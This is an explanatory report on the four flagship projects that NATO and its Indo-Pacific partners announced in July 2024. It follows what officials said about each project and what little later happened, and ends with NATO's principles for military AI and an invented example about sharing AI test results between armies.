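# The 2024 flagship projects of NATO and its four Indo-Pacific partners

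## What the official texts of July 2024 announced

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), founded in Washington in April 1949, is a military alliance of 32 European and North American countries, which it calls Allies. Under Article 5 of the founding treaty, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) on that year's summit paraphrases it, an attack on one is an attack on all. NATO also cooperates with countries outside the alliance, which it calls partners. A partner may train with Allies, exchange information with them or join their operations, but Article 5 does not protect it.

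NATO officials call four of the alliance's partners, Australia, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea, the Indo-Pacific Four, or IP4 (US officials in 2024 also wrote "Indo-Pacific Partners", or IPP). In July 2024, around a summit in Washington that marked the alliance's 75th anniversary, NATO and the IP4 announced four "flagship projects" on support for Ukraine, cyber defence, disinformation, and technology (chiefly artificial intelligence). Officials described the projects in about a dozen speeches, statements and summaries within a week, but the passages about them would fit on a single page.

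### How the four partners came to Washington

NATO's ties with the four countries are older than the group. Japan and NATO first made contact in the early 1990s. New Zealand has worked with the alliance for more than 25 years, including in Bosnia and Afghanistan. Australia and South Korea opened a dialogue with it in 2005. According to a second White House fact sheet, dated 11 July 2024 and devoted to the partners, each of the four moved to a formal cooperation programme with NATO between 2012 and 2014.

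The group became prominent in 2022. In April of that year NATO and the four partners agreed an Agenda for Tackling Shared Security Challenges, which covered cyber defence, technology, hybrid threats (hostile acts short of open war), maritime security and the security effects of climate change. In June the four countries' leaders attended a NATO summit for the first time, in Madrid. There the Allies adopted a new Strategic Concept, the alliance's core policy document and the first to mention the Indo-Pacific. The leaders came again to Vilnius in July 2023, and Washington was their third summit in a row, according to NATO's (2026) background text on its relations with Japan. In July 2026 NATO's Secretary General, Mark Rutte, convened the four for about half an hour at the Ankara summit, according to Jiji Press' *NATO, Indo-Pacific Partners Pledge Deeper Cooperation*.

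NATO still works with its four partners mostly country by country. In 2024, an expert study group at the United States Institute of Peace judged that each partner's bilateral tie with NATO was "of primary importance", even as the four met more often and at higher levels. Australia is closest to the alliance's military structure and has a special status as an Enhanced Opportunities Partner.

NATO and each partner manage these bilateral ties mainly through an Individually Tailored Partnership Programme (ITPP), an agreed document listing what they will work on together. Australia, Japan and South Korea agreed theirs in July 2023, and New Zealand followed in 2024. In the White House summary, South Korea's programme includes counterterrorism and defence against chemical and nuclear agents, Japan's includes disaster relief and strategic communication, and New Zealand's includes climate change.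 All four include cyber defence and science and technology. This overlap makes the flagship projects hard to trace, because a cyber meeting between NATO and Japan, for example, could be part of the group project or routine work under Japan's own programme.

### A week of announcements

The phrase "flagship projects" was in public use before the summit opened. On 5 July Jens Stoltenberg, then Secretary General, said at a NATO press conference that the alliance would build on its cooperation with the four partners through "flagship projects on Ukraine, cyber, and new technologies". A South Korean journalist asked what the Ukraine project would be. He replied that the projects were partly about the medical rehabilitation of Ukrainian soldiers and partly about technology. He called them "concrete projects, where we can do more together", and distinguished work under the "flagship project concept"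 from work that NATO and South Korea do bilaterally.

That answer is the closest thing to a definition in that month's record. It presents a flagship project as a named area in which NATO works with the four partners as a group, alongside the separate ITPPs. The label does not imply a treaty or a joint force. The projects also appear as "NATO-IP4 Priority Cooperation Initiatives" in the South Korean site djournal.kr's account of President Yoon Suk Yeol's meeting with Stoltenberg.

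Also on 5 July, a US official gave a looser list in the White House's *Background Press Call Previewing the NATO Summit* (2024). It began with "resilience in the region", which did not become a separate project, and ended with "tech cooperation, emerging technologies".

The first prominent American announcement came four days later, on 9 July, when Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, spoke to a defence industry forum at the US Chamber of Commerce. Most of the speech dealt with military spending, arms production and Ukraine. Near the end of *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan at the NATO Summit Defense Industry Forum*, Sullivan (2024) promised "four new joint projects on Ukraine, on artificial intelligence, on disinformation, and on cybersecurity". He said their common aim was to apply the strengths of "highly capable democracies" to shared global problems.

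On 10 July, the Allies' heads of state and government issued the Washington Summit Declaration. In the thirtieth of its 38 paragraphs, which concerns the Indo-Pacific, they wrote that they were enhancing practical cooperation with the four partners, including through flagship projects on support for Ukraine, cyber defence, countering disinformation, and technology. They added that the projects would improve the two sides' ability to work together on shared security interests.

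The declaration is a text of the Allies alone, so it cannot by itself establish what the partners accepted. For that one has to look at what the partners and their hosts put out the next day. Prime Minister Kishida Fumio told reporters that "agreement was reached between the IP4 and NATO regarding flagship projects", according to the transcript in The World and Japan Database's *Press Conference by Prime Minister Kishida* (2024). New Zealand's prime minister, Christopher Luxon, who chaired a separate meeting of the four, welcomed the projects in a statement carried in Scoop's *Prime Minister Leads Indo-Pacific Four At NATO* (2024). And according to Biden (2024), in *Readout of President Biden's Meeting with NATO's Indo-Pacific Partners*, the leaders present "welcomed the four new flagship projects" and agreed to build on them "in the months and years ahead". (A readout is a government's own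 short summary of a meeting.)

That meeting lasted about ten minutes, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Informal Talks among Japan-Australia-New Zealand-ROK (IP4) Leaders* (2024), so the leaders can hardly have worked out the projects there. The Allies, the four partners and the European Union held their formal session behind closed doors. Stoltenberg's *Opening remarks* (2024) to that session, a few sentences spoken before the press left, did not mention the projects. He had already described them on 5 July, so officials had presumably settled the outline beforehand. No record of the officials' talks is public.

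### The wording, project by project

The texts name the same four areas but describe them differently. The table lists the texts by date and stays close to their wording.

| Text | Ukraine | Cyber | Disinformation | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO press conference, 5 July 2024 | Ukraine; medical rehabilitation of soldiers | cyber | not named | new technologies |
| Sullivan, speech, 9 July | Ukraine | cybersecurity | disinformation | artificial intelligence |
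| White House summit fact sheet, 10 July | support for Ukraine | enhancing cooperation on cyber defence | exchanging information on the challenges | artificial intelligence, "through an expert group" |
| NATO summit declaration, 10 July | supporting Ukraine | cyber defence | countering disinformation | technology |
| White House fact sheet on the partners, 11 July | support to Ukraine | cyber defence | countering hostile information including disinformation | technology |
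| Biden, readout, 11 July | support to Ukraine | cyber defence | exchanging information on the challenges | artificial intelligence |
| NATO closing press conference, 11 July | support to Ukraine | cybersecurity | disinformation | artificial intelligence |
| NATO background text, July 2026 | support on military healthcare | cyber defence | countering disinformation | technology such as artificial intelligence |

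Cyber defence is the steadiest entry, and also the emptiest. Nobody in July 2024 added a detail to it beyond "enhancing cooperation".

The Ukraine project is narrower than most of the summit texts suggest. The declaration, the American texts and Stoltenberg's closing press conference did not specify what "support for Ukraine" meant, but NATO's later background text confines it to military healthcare. The medical focus dates from before the summit, when Stoltenberg spoke of medical rehabilitation. Luxon's statement at the summit mentioned "military healthcare in Ukraine", and a month later the Government of Japan's *Japan and NATO* (2024) described support "in the medical field" as one of the flagship projects. In June, South Korea had also given $12 million for a military rehabilitation centre through NATO's Comprehensive Assistance Package, the channel for non-lethal aid to Ukraine. The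 White House listed that gift as part of South Korea's own aid and did not connect it to the flagship project, though the subject is closely related.

On disinformation, two of the three White House texts of 10 and 11 July refer to exchanging information "on the challenges". The third goes further and refers to countering "hostile information including disinformation", which means acting against it, for instance by exposing a campaign or answering it in public. "Hostile information" is a wider term that might include accurate material a state spreads to do harm, but the White House did not define it. The safest reading is that the governments had agreed at least to share what they knew. These texts do not make clear whether they had agreed to do more.

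The choice of word matters most for the technology project, because "technology" in the declaration could cover quantum computing or biotechnology as easily as AI. Officials evidently had AI in mind, and "technology" was the broader heading that 32 governments put in their negotiated text. The White House used "artificial intelligence" on 10 July, and on 11 July it used "technology" in one document and "artificial intelligence" in another. At the closing NATO press conference, Stoltenberg also listed artificial intelligence among the projects that "we launched". These statements don't fit well with a change of plan or a disagreement between Washington and its Allies. NATO later combined the two terms in the phrase "technology such as artificial intelligence".

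The summit fact sheet of 10 July also contains the only concrete arrangement in these documents, a promise to engage on AI "through an expert group". The White House did not say who was in the group, what it would do or whether it already existed. Elsewhere in the declaration, the Allies undertook to carry out NATO's revised AI strategy but did not link it to the four partners.

### The reasons the governments gave

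Nearly every text mentions North Korea. It had sent Russia artillery shells and ballistic missiles for use in Ukraine, in breach of UN Security Council resolutions. What Russia might give in return alarmed governments in Asia as well as Europe. The White House noted that Russia was supplying North Korea with more refined petroleum than the UN allowed, and that it had blocked the renewal of the panel that monitored sanctions. Stoltenberg said on 5 July that he feared Russian help for North Korea's missile and nuclear programmes.

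China is the other recurring subject. The Allies objected to its trade with Russia in dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses. Sullivan mentioned microelectronics and technologies used in cruise missiles, and the official on the White House call of 5 July said that about 90 percent of Russia's semiconductors came from China. The declaration uses harsher language on China, and Beijing responded to it.

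The governments generalised from both cases, claiming that European and Indo-Pacific security depend on each other. The Allies had put this cautiously in the 2022 Strategic Concept, writing that developments in the Indo-Pacific "can directly affect Euro-Atlantic security". The Washington declaration omits the word "can". Japan went further. According to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024), Kishida and Stoltenberg welcomed the projects at their meeting on 11 July on the premise that the security of the two regions is "inseparable".

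These are reasons for NATO and the four partners to cooperate, but they explain the choice of projects less well. Aid to Ukraine follows from them directly. Cyber defence and disinformation follow fairly easily, since the Allies accused both Russia and China of hostile activity in those areas and the White House described both fields as cross-border problems. The only specific reason the texts give for including AI is Sullivan's remark about the strengths of democracies.

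### What the texts leave out

None of the July texts gives a budget for any of the four projects. The sums they mention, such as Japan's $67 million for drone-detection systems and other equipment, are national contributions to Ukraine. No text names a lead country or a responsible NATO office. Luxon chaired the meeting of the four, but chairing it did not involve running a project. The texts set no deadlines. The readout mentions only "the months and years ahead" and a meeting of foreign ministers, expected later in 2024, on cooperation in general. A reader could in principle check whether the AI expert group met or whether Ukrainian soldiers received medical rehabilitation, but the governments promised nothing as specific on cyber defence or disinformation.

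Summit declarations are usually vague, but this one was precise about aid to Ukraine. The Allies promised at least €40 billion within the next year, listed the kinds of spending that would count, and committed to report on it twice a year. Stoltenberg also gave the location in Germany, the commander's rank and a staff of around 700 for NATO's new command to coordinate aid and training for Ukraine. The texts gave no comparable details about the flagship projects, which suggests either that the projects were small or that their details were still open, though the texts do not show which.

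A declaration or a readout is good evidence of what governments agreed to attempt and what wording they could all accept, but it does little to show that anybody then did the work. At a summit, a project can be "launched" by announcement alone, before it has staff or a first meeting. Later official statements have the same weakness. In June 2025, at the summit in The Hague, Rutte and the four partners declared in a joint NATO statement that their cooperation was "deepening through our Flagship Projects". In July 2026, when Rutte received Japan's defence minister in Brussels, NATO's background text to the news still mentioned the projects' launch in Washington two years before, and gave no results.

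## Ukraine, cyber defence and disinformation: the record since 2024

Since the Washington Summit, officials have publicly linked two events to these three projects: a conference on disinformation in Tokyo in February 2025 and a cyber summit in Prague in March 2026. The four partners have also given Ukraine a good deal of money and equipment, some of it for military medicine, but neither they nor NATO has said which of this aid, if any, is part of the Ukraine project.

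### Ukraine: military healthcare

NATO's *Relations with partners in the Indo-Pacific region*, updated in September 2026, still describes the project only as one on military healthcare, which could mean treating the wounded, training medics or helping amputees recover. It is also slightly uncertain whether the original emphasis was on rehabilitation. Ukrinform's *Stoltenberg announces 'flagship project' with South Korea on Ukraine*, which relays a report by the South Korean agency Yonhap, quotes Stoltenberg on the "medical education" of soldiers rather than their rehabilitation, though this may be a translation error.

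The most likely channel for such a project is NATO's Comprehensive Assistance Package (CAP) of non-lethal aid. Allied leaders set it up in 2016 to help Ukraine reform its armed forces, and added urgent deliveries of supplies after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. According to NATO, a board of NATO and Ukrainian officials identifies Ukraine's needs and chooses which projects to support. The NATO-Ukraine Council, where the Allies and Ukraine sit as equals, oversees the policy. Allies and partners contribute money or goods to a single trust fund, which by October 2026 had received over €1.4 billion and was supporting more than 70 projects.

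The main medical project under the CAP is Renovator. NATO launched it in 2023, a year before the flagship projects, to rebuild and equip five military rehabilitation centres in Ukraine. It has a budget of €100 million and has also helped to provide surgery, prosthetic limbs and training for Ukrainian doctors, psychologists and physiotherapists. In October 2025 NATO announced that Latvia had become the fifth and last lead nation, alongside Lithuania, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom. All five are Allies, though a partner could still pay towards Renovator through the trust fund. The announcement did not mention the Indo-Pacific partners.

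Of the gifts recorded in July 2024, South Korea's $12 million for a rehabilitation centre fits the project best. New Zealand's was closer in timing, since it announced new money for medical rehabilitation and drones on 10 July, the day the Allies issued their declaration. Japan's $67 million for drone detection and other equipment fits poorly, and some of it may predate the project. The news agency Interfax-Ukraine reported that Japan's foreign minister, Kamikawa Yoko, had already announced about $37 million for drone detection on a visit to Kyiv the previous winter. The White House (2024) listed all three countries' gifts as national aid, not as part of the flagship project.

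Rutte came nearest to making the connection in April 2025, in a joint statement with Japan's prime minister, Ishiba Shigeru. In *石破総理とルッテNATO事務総長による共同声明（概要）* (2025), the Japanese summary by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he welcomes Japan's contributions through the CAP trust fund, especially those for military medicine and rehabilitation. But that remark is in a passage on the war. He thanks Japan for its part in the flagship projects in a separate passage on its cooperation with NATO, where his only example is the Tokyo conference.

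The partners have given more since, much of it unrelated to medicine. In July 2025 NATO and the United States launched the Prioritised Ukraine Requirements List (PURL), through which governments pay for American arms and equipment that Ukraine needs. According to Euromaidan Press' *Australia and New Zealand join NATO-US arms initiative for Ukraine*, the two countries became the first partners to join in December 2025, with over $71 million. Japan followed in May 2026 with $14.7 million for non-lethal equipment only. Its foreign ministry said in *Japan's Contribution to NATO's "Prioritised Ukraine Requirements List (PURL)"* (2026) that it expected the equipment to be in line with what Japan had funded under the CAP.

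South Korea has stayed out of PURL because it will not supply weapons even indirectly. But *NATO's Ankara Summit* (Finkelstein, 2026) reports that it pledged another $100 million in non-lethal aid shortly before the summit. In June 2026 Australia promised a further $100 million, presumably in Australian dollars, for military equipment. Japan is sending four officers to the NATO command in Germany that coordinates training and arms deliveries for Ukraine, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet. Australia and New Zealand already contribute to that command.

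No account of these later donations links them to the flagship project. All four countries were aiding Ukraine before July 2024 and would probably have made most of these donations without the project. It may be little more than a shared name for medical donations that each country makes separately. The four have not said publicly that they plan those donations together.

### Cyber defence: an annual summit

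On 16 March 2026, officials from the Allies and the four partners met in Prague for the Cyber Champions Summit, a yearly meeting of senior political, military and technical experts. In its account, NATO called cyber defence "one of the Flagship Projects that steer practical collaboration". It reported that the participants had agreed to develop their cooperation, including through more exchanges between experts at all three levels.

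They also discussed artificial intelligence, which they thought could enable "faster detection and scalable defence". "Scalable" presumably means able to protect more networks without a matching rise in staff. They wanted to anticipate attacks, not only react to them. NATO reported no joint AI tool or programme.

The account from the host, the Czech cyber security agency, names some participants but adds little substance. According to NÚKIB (2026), President Petr Pavel gave the opening remarks, and the agency's director, Lukáš Kintr, called for systematic information sharing and joint work on preventing and responding to incidents. NATO's assistant secretary general for cyber, Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, said they had agreed "to take the next steps". Much of the rest of his statement repeats, almost word for word, a passage on defence spending and industry from the joint statement at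 The Hague nine months earlier. Neither NATO nor the Czech agency said how often the experts would meet or what they would exchange.

The summits are also older than the flagship project. Lithuania's Ministry of National Defence held the first in Vilnius in April 2023, more than a year before the meeting in Washington. The second took place in Sydney on 4 September 2024, eight weeks after the project's launch. *Cyber Champions Summit* (Australian Department of Home Affairs, 2024), the participants' statement, sets out three priorities: sharing information, protecting critical infrastructure, and countering cyber threats "related to disinformation". It calls the summit "a flagship event" but does not mention the flagship project, referring only to the use of "existing NATO+IP4 lines of effort" on a voluntary basis.

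The most practical activity took place around the third summit, in Seoul in September 2025. South Korea hosted an exercise called APEX that week, with more than 200 participants from 25 countries. According to the Czech agency NÚKIB (2025), Czech specialists formed a team with South Koreans and Norwegians, and the organisers included real attacks from South Korea that year. NÚKIB described APEX as an international exercise but did not attribute it to NATO or to the flagship project. Japan will host the next summit in 2027.

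Some cyber work belongs to the bilateral programmes instead. In its April 2025 statement with Japan, NATO listed a Japan-NATO cyber dialogue that began in 2023 and Japan's part in two NATO-linked exercises, Cyber Coalition and Locked Shields. The same list includes Japan's attendance at the Sydney summit, so it is hard to say what the flagship project added. The project gave an existing meeting a place in a larger programme, and in Prague it may have helped persuade governments that their experts should talk more often.

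### Disinformation: a conference and a research network

Japan took the lead on disinformation. At the Washington Summit, it announced that it would host a conference within its 2024 fiscal year, according to *Japan-NATO Conference on Strategic Communications* (2025) by Croatia's Ministry of Foreign and European Affairs. Japan held the conference in Tokyo on 3 February 2025. Its subject was strategic communications, the official term for planned public messaging in support of a policy, and it focused on countering disinformation. Officials from NATO, the four partners and the European Union attended, including Marie-Doha Besancenot, then NATO's assistant secretary general for public diplomacy.

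The conference arose from both the flagship project and a cooperation document between Japan and NATO that makes strategic communications a priority, according to Arab News Japan's *Japan hosts conference with NATO on strategic communications and disinformation* (2025), which drew on the Japanese foreign ministry. Rutte confirmed the link to the flagship project when he thanked Japan in April, so the conference is the best-documented event in any of the three projects. Even so, officials counted it as both bilateral and group work.

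The participants exchanged views on the information environment in the Indo-Pacific and on future cooperation. This fulfils the modest 2024 promise to exchange information but falls well short of a joint response to a hostile campaign. Japan has also sent an official to NATO's centre for strategic communications. Three days before the conference, Besancenot spoke at the Tokyo launch of a NATO-Japan Expert Hub, an event that included a closed session on threat assessments. According to the European Values Center for Security Policy's *European Values and RCAST Launch the NATO-Japan Expert Hub* (2025), the hub is meant to deepen engagement with Japan, not with the four partners as a group.

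A second hub, the Indo-Pacific and Euro-Atlantic Hub for Shared Security Challenges, does cover all four partners. Launched on 24 February 2026, it links twelve of their think tanks and university centres online. NATO funds it with a grant and intends to add institutes from Allied countries later. Boris Ruge, the assistant secretary general for political affairs and security policy, gave the keynote speech.

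Disinformation was a major reason for the network. NATO's officer for the partners, Sophie Larder, wrote of "an exponential rise in disinformation and misrepresentation of what we are doing". But nobody at the launch is on record as calling the hub part of the flagship project. In *New research hub assesses shared security challenges in the Indo-Pacific and Euro-Atlantic*, Ruge listed the joint initiatives of 2024 as cyber defence, hybrid threats, disruptive technologies and Ukraine, and did not include the hub.

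The work also differs, because in 2024 governments committed to informing one another, whereas the hub is meant to inform the public, partly about NATO itself. Critics could therefore call it publicity for the organisation that funds it. NATO also supported the article in which Ruge and Larder made their case, though the authors were responsible for its content. Another author, Alex Bristow of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, was fairly unenthusiastic about the group. He wanted NATO and the four to prioritise hybrid threats such as disinformation, but he wrote that Australia values practical cooperation "more than the political profile of the IP4".

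### Leaders turn to the defence industry

Ministers have kept meeting since 2024, but they have talked increasingly about arms production. In October 2024 the partners took part in a meeting of NATO defence ministers for the first time. When the foreign ministers met in April 2025, defence-industrial cooperation topped the agenda, according to The Japan Times (2025). At The Hague that June, Rutte and the partners gave the flagship projects one sentence in their joint statement, published by NATO, and far more space to supply chains, procurement, munitions and common standards. They promised to build on their "regular cooperation on emerging and disruptive technologies" and to look for ways to involve start-ups, but did not mention AI.

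At the Ankara meeting on 7 July 2026, Rutte and the partners' representatives agreed to strengthen cooperation in areas such as the defence industry, cyberspace and technology, according to a Japanese account quoted in *Nato, Indo-Pacific 4 vow defence, tech boost as China-Russia ties spark alarm* (Choi, 2026). Two of those three areas overlap with the flagship projects. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, was the only one of the four partners' leaders to attend. Japan sent its foreign and defence ministers, New Zealand its defence minister, and Australia its minister for defence industry.

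Finkelstein, of the American research organisation CNA, contrasts this turnout with Washington, where he counts all four leaders. He probably counts one too many, since Bristow wrote in early 2026 that Australia's prime minister had missed the previous two summits, which would include Washington. Turnout still fell, and the Allies' declaration at Ankara did not mention the Indo-Pacific, to which they had given a paragraph in 2024. Finkelstein expects joint development, production and sales of arms to become central to the relationship. He mentions each country's bilateral programme but not the flagship projects. The European Values Center for Security Policy's *Ukraine May Be Just the Beginning* finds the most progress in aid to Ukraine and in the defence industry.

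NATO still uses the flagship format, however. At Ankara it launched flagship projects with Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (NATO, 2026). The Allies had just condemned Iran's attacks across the Gulf, and the projects covered timely subjects, including anti-drone work and maritime security (Porter, 2026), counter-terrorism, and defence against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (The Brussels Times, 2026).

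These projects quickly became easier to follow than the older ones. According to NATO, its envoy for the region, Javier Colomina, visited Norfolk, Virginia, a week after the summit to discuss their implementation with the admiral who heads Allied Command Transformation. On 24 and 25 November NATO's regional centre in Kuwait held a tabletop exercise on terrorists' use of drones. More than 40 people took part, and NATO presented it as flagship work. No comparable official or command appears in the public record for the Indo-Pacific projects. One reason may be that NATO has no centre in the Indo-Pacific like the one in Kuwait, having shelved a plan for a liaison office in Tokyo.

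### Practical limits, and the case for quiet work

Two networks of former officials and specialists, the European Leadership Network and the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), published an assessment of the partnership in July 2026. The assessment, APLN's *Institutional cooperation between NATO and IP4* (2026), draws on unofficial discussions that 13 experts from both regions held between December 2025 and April 2026. All 13 endorsed it in a personal capacity. NATO's Science for Peace and Security Programme paid for the research, although the paper describes the views as the authors' own. A NATO grant is more likely to encourage optimism about NATO than pessimism, so the experts' doubts deserve more weight than their enthusiasm. However, the paper reports expert judgement, gives few cases that a reader could check, and does not discuss the flagship projects.

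The experts' largest doubt concerns the United States. Governments had pursued the partnership partly to show Washington that its allies in Europe and Asia were working together, so that it need not choose between the two regions. But the second Trump administration wants European allies to take on more of their own defence, and its National Security Strategy of December 2025 warns against the perception of NATO as a "perpetually expanding alliance". The experts add that American pressure over Greenland and the use of force in Venezuela and Iran have made it harder to present the partnership as a defence of international rules. But they think doubts about Washington could also lead European allies and the four partners to work together more closely.

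Limited capacity also constrains cooperation. Russia's war on Ukraine takes up much of NATO's money and attention, and the Allies have no common strategy for the Indo-Pacific. Some worry that work outside Europe will distract NATO from its main task. The partners face extra paperwork and possible trouble with trading partners, and they differ over China. The four rarely act together except in dealings with NATO, and nobody coordinates them.

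The experts' complaint about information sharing is directly relevant to cyber defence and disinformation, two areas in which governments had promised to exchange information. The experts write that the partners have in the past supplied intelligence for NATO reports and then lacked the clearance to read the finished documents. They do not say how often this happened or whether it affected either project. But a partner that cannot read the reports it contributed to has less reason to contribute again. The experts list two-way sharing first among their recommendations.

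The experts therefore conclude that NATO and its four partners cannot at present manage a crisis together as institutions, though one member of the group thought the partners' work with NATO on Ukraine already counted as doing so. They think prevention is more realistic and favour durable, low-profile cooperation between working-level officials. NATO decides by consensus, so a visible new strategy needs the agreement of every Ally, including the United States, and that agreement is currently hard to get. Officials can exchange assessments or prepare public messages with much less political attention. The experts suggest that each partner post a liaison officer to NATO headquarters and that senior officials from the four meet regularly to set a yearly agenda. They advise against a permanent secretariat, which could take on too many tasks and strain resources.

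They also warn that top-down schemes often produce a "mismatch of expectations and actual activities". The flagship projects are open to that criticism because leaders announced them at a summit with little public detail. Quiet work among officials would avoid the problem, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether any work was being done.

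## The artificial intelligence project: what is known

Governments have published little about the AI project beyond its name. The White House's *The 2024 NATO Summit in Washington* (2024) gives the most specific description so far, "engaging on Artificial Intelligence through an expert group". No later public trace of that group has turned up, whether a meeting, a workshop, a paper or a lead country. The group may still have met, since a single meeting of experts would be easy to miss among the many documents that five or more ministries publish.

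### The official record

The closest thing to a follow-up was a meeting in Brussels on 17 October 2024, where the partners joined NATO's defence ministers. NATO (2024) reported that the ministers discussed how to "harness new technologies, including artificial intelligence", as well as cyber defence, disinformation and support for Ukraine. Those are the subjects of the four flagship projects, so the ministers were probably reviewing their progress. But with 32 Allies, four partners and the European Union in one session, they can't have discussed any project in much depth.

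Later accounts of the partners' meetings don't mention AI by name. The joint statement at The Hague omits it, and Japan's Ministry of Defense's *Meeting between NATO Secretary General Rutte and Indo-Pacific Partners* (2026) refers only to "technology" in its overview of the Ankara meeting. The ministry also lists strategic communications, so three of its four areas for closer cooperation match flagship projects, though it does not use that label. NATO (2026) added nothing on AI in its background text two weeks later or in its September update to its page on the four partners. The only recorded discussion of AI under a flagship project took place in Prague, under the cyber project.

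NATO publicises flagship work when it has something to show. It published its account of the Gulf partners' exercise in Kuwait within a week. Its silence on the AI project for more than two years suggests that little has happened, though experts comparing the weaknesses of military software would also have good reason to keep quiet.

### NATO's principles for military AI

No details of the project have been published, so NATO's AI policy is the best guide to what its officials would have brought to an expert group. The Allies' first AI strategy, adopted in 2021, set out six Principles of Responsible Use, which apply to every kind of AI from development to retirement. The table illustrates them with an invented example, a program that marks military vehicles in drone footage.

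| Principle | What the Allies committed to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Follow national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where they apply | Commanders do not attack a vehicle merely because the program has marked it; they must still distinguish military targets from civilians |
| Responsibility and accountability | Use judgement and care, and keep a human clearly responsible | A named officer answers for a strike that relied on a wrong mark |
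| Explainability and traceability | Make AI understandable enough for people to review its methods and sources | Investigators can find out which image and which version of the program produced a mark |
| Reliability | Define what the AI is for, and test it for that use throughout its life | Engineers who tested the program in open country test it again before soldiers use it in a city |
| Governability | Be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off | Operators notice that the program is marking ambulances and shut it down |
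| Bias mitigation | Take active steps to reduce unintended bias in AI and its data | Engineers add footage from other regions, so that the program does not mistake unfamiliar farm lorries for army ones |

The principles leave each government a lot of discretion. In three of the six, the Allies promised "appropriate" levels of judgement, "appropriately" understandable systems and "appropriate" human-machine interaction. They did not promise that a person would approve every attack. One army could have an analyst check each mark while another checked only a sample, and both could plausibly claim to comply.

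The Allies called the principles a "baseline" and noted that some Allies already had national principles. According to Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024), the six principles strongly reflect five that the US Defense Department had adopted a year earlier. The commitment covers only NATO and the Allies, so a partner would not take it on simply by sending someone to an expert group.

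### The revised strategy of July 2024

NATO released a summary of its revised AI strategy on 10 July 2024, the same day as the summit declaration. Breaking Defense noted at the time that the full document was not public. The Allies kept the six principles and mostly added material on generative AI, testing and the speed of adoption.

ChatGPT did not exist when the Allies wrote the first strategy. In the second, NATO described systems that produce text, computer code, images and audio at "near-limitless volume", and called it vital to use them "as soon as possible" where applicable. The summary does not specify what NATO should use them for. Breaking Defense noted that American defence and intelligence agencies were using language models at the time to condense contracts, logistics data and intelligence reports. The Allies also warned that AI-enabled disinformation could affect elections and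 demoralise armies, which links the AI project to the one on disinformation.

In 2021 the Allies committed to testing AI throughout its life, and they expected NATO's AI test centres to develop best practices. In 2024 they set a goal of an alliance-wide system for testing and validating AI. It would use test centres linked to DIANA, the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic, which helps companies develop technology for military use. They also wrote that NATO needed to better understand what laboratories, skilled testers and certification bodies existed. So when the flagship project began, the Allies were still building a common approach to testing among themselves and had no finished system to offer partners.

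To adopt AI faster, the Allies wanted "measurable steps" to bring it into their forces through NATO's defence planning process, which sets targets for what each country should be able to contribute. They also wanted more staff with AI skills.

The strategy mentions partners in one of its nine desired outcomes and two of its 20 paragraphs. The Allies thought "like-minded" partners could work with them on methods of adopting AI, reducing its risks and shaping international norms. They also favoured joint research, with support from NATO's Science for Peace and Security Programme. The summary names no partner country and does not mention the flagship projects. Its passages on testing concern Allied facilities, and its goal of making AI systems work together applies "throughout the Alliance". This suggests that the Allies saw partners mainly as countries to consult and do research with, and less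 as future users of the same tested systems.

### What the partners already had

AI was already on the agenda between Japan and NATO. The Japanese Foreign Ministry's summary of the programme they agreed in 2023, *日・ＮＡＴＯ国別適合パートナーシップ計画（ＩＴＰＰ）*, lists 16 areas of cooperation. The first three are cyber defence, strategic communications, and emerging and disruptive technologies such as AI and quantum technology. Japan's programme therefore covered three of the four flagship subjects a year before the Washington Summit.

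The other partners had different interests. *Beyond alignment* (Abbott, 2025), a study for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, compares the four programmes and gives a timeline of each country's agreements with NATO. The table combines the comparison and the timeline.

| Partner | Emphasis on cyber and emerging technology | Information security agreement | Joined NATO's Science and Technology Board |
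|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Cyber and data security | 2007 | 2015 |
| Japan | Standards, joint research, data security | 2010 | 2020 |
| New Zealand | Governance, norms, information integrity | 2007 | none listed |
| South Korea | Cyber and AI cooperation | none listed | 2025 |

"None listed" means only that Abbott's timeline has no such entry. The board gives partners a say in the direction of NATO's scientific research, and South Korea joined it in March 2025, eight months after the flagship projects were launched. Abbott does not connect the two events.

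A group project could give all four partners a place to discuss military AI with the Allies together, which these arrangements lack. That would matter most to New Zealand if it has no seat on the board. But a country mainly interested in norms would want a different project from one that wants joint research. Abbott argues that the tailored programmes have made it harder in general to form a common agenda, although emerging technology is one of the areas where all four overlap.

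Some common ground also lay outside NATO. The Allies cited the UN General Assembly's resolution on AI in their 2024 strategy, and American officials had been leading an international effort to agree on good practice in military AI.

### Illustration: relying on another army's test

The following case and its figures are invented. An Allied army has tested the vehicle-marking program described above, and the Australian army wants to use it without repeating all the tests.

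The two armies would have to start with the data. If the Ally tested the program on footage of northern European fields in winter, the Australians could learn little from the results about how it performs over tropical forest or red desert. They would need to know which landscapes, cameras and vehicles the test covered, and might have to supply their own footage.

They would also have to agree on what counts as a good result. Suppose the program finds 95 percent of military vehicles and wrongly marks 1 percent of civilian ones. If the Ally tested it on 10,000 vehicles, half of them military, it would mark 4,750 correctly and 50 wrongly, so 99 percent of its marks would be right. If the Australians then used the same program where only one vehicle in a hundred is military, it would find 95 of the 100 military vehicles among 10,000, but it would also mark 99 of the 9,900 civilian ones. More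 than half of its marks would be wrong. An army that had read only "99 percent" in the test report would trust the program far too much.

The Ally may have assumed that an analyst would check every mark before anyone acted on it. If the Australians have fewer analysts and send the marks straight to a commander's map, they are using an untested system, because the analyst's check was one of its safeguards. To keep the program under human control, the armies would have to agree on who checks the marks, who may switch the program off and who answers for a mistake.

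Secrecy is another obstacle. The test report might reveal what the Ally's drones can see and how to fool the program, and some of the footage might belong to a third country. Australia's 2007 agreement with NATO provides a basis for exchanging classified information, but it does not oblige an Ally to share any particular report. Partners have already had trouble reading NATO documents they had contributed to. Each time the developer retrained the program, the two armies would also have to decide whether the old test was still valid.

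An expert group could do useful work on any of these questions without building anything. For example, it could draft a standard form for test reports that requires testers to state the share of military vehicles in the sample.

### Proposals in 2026

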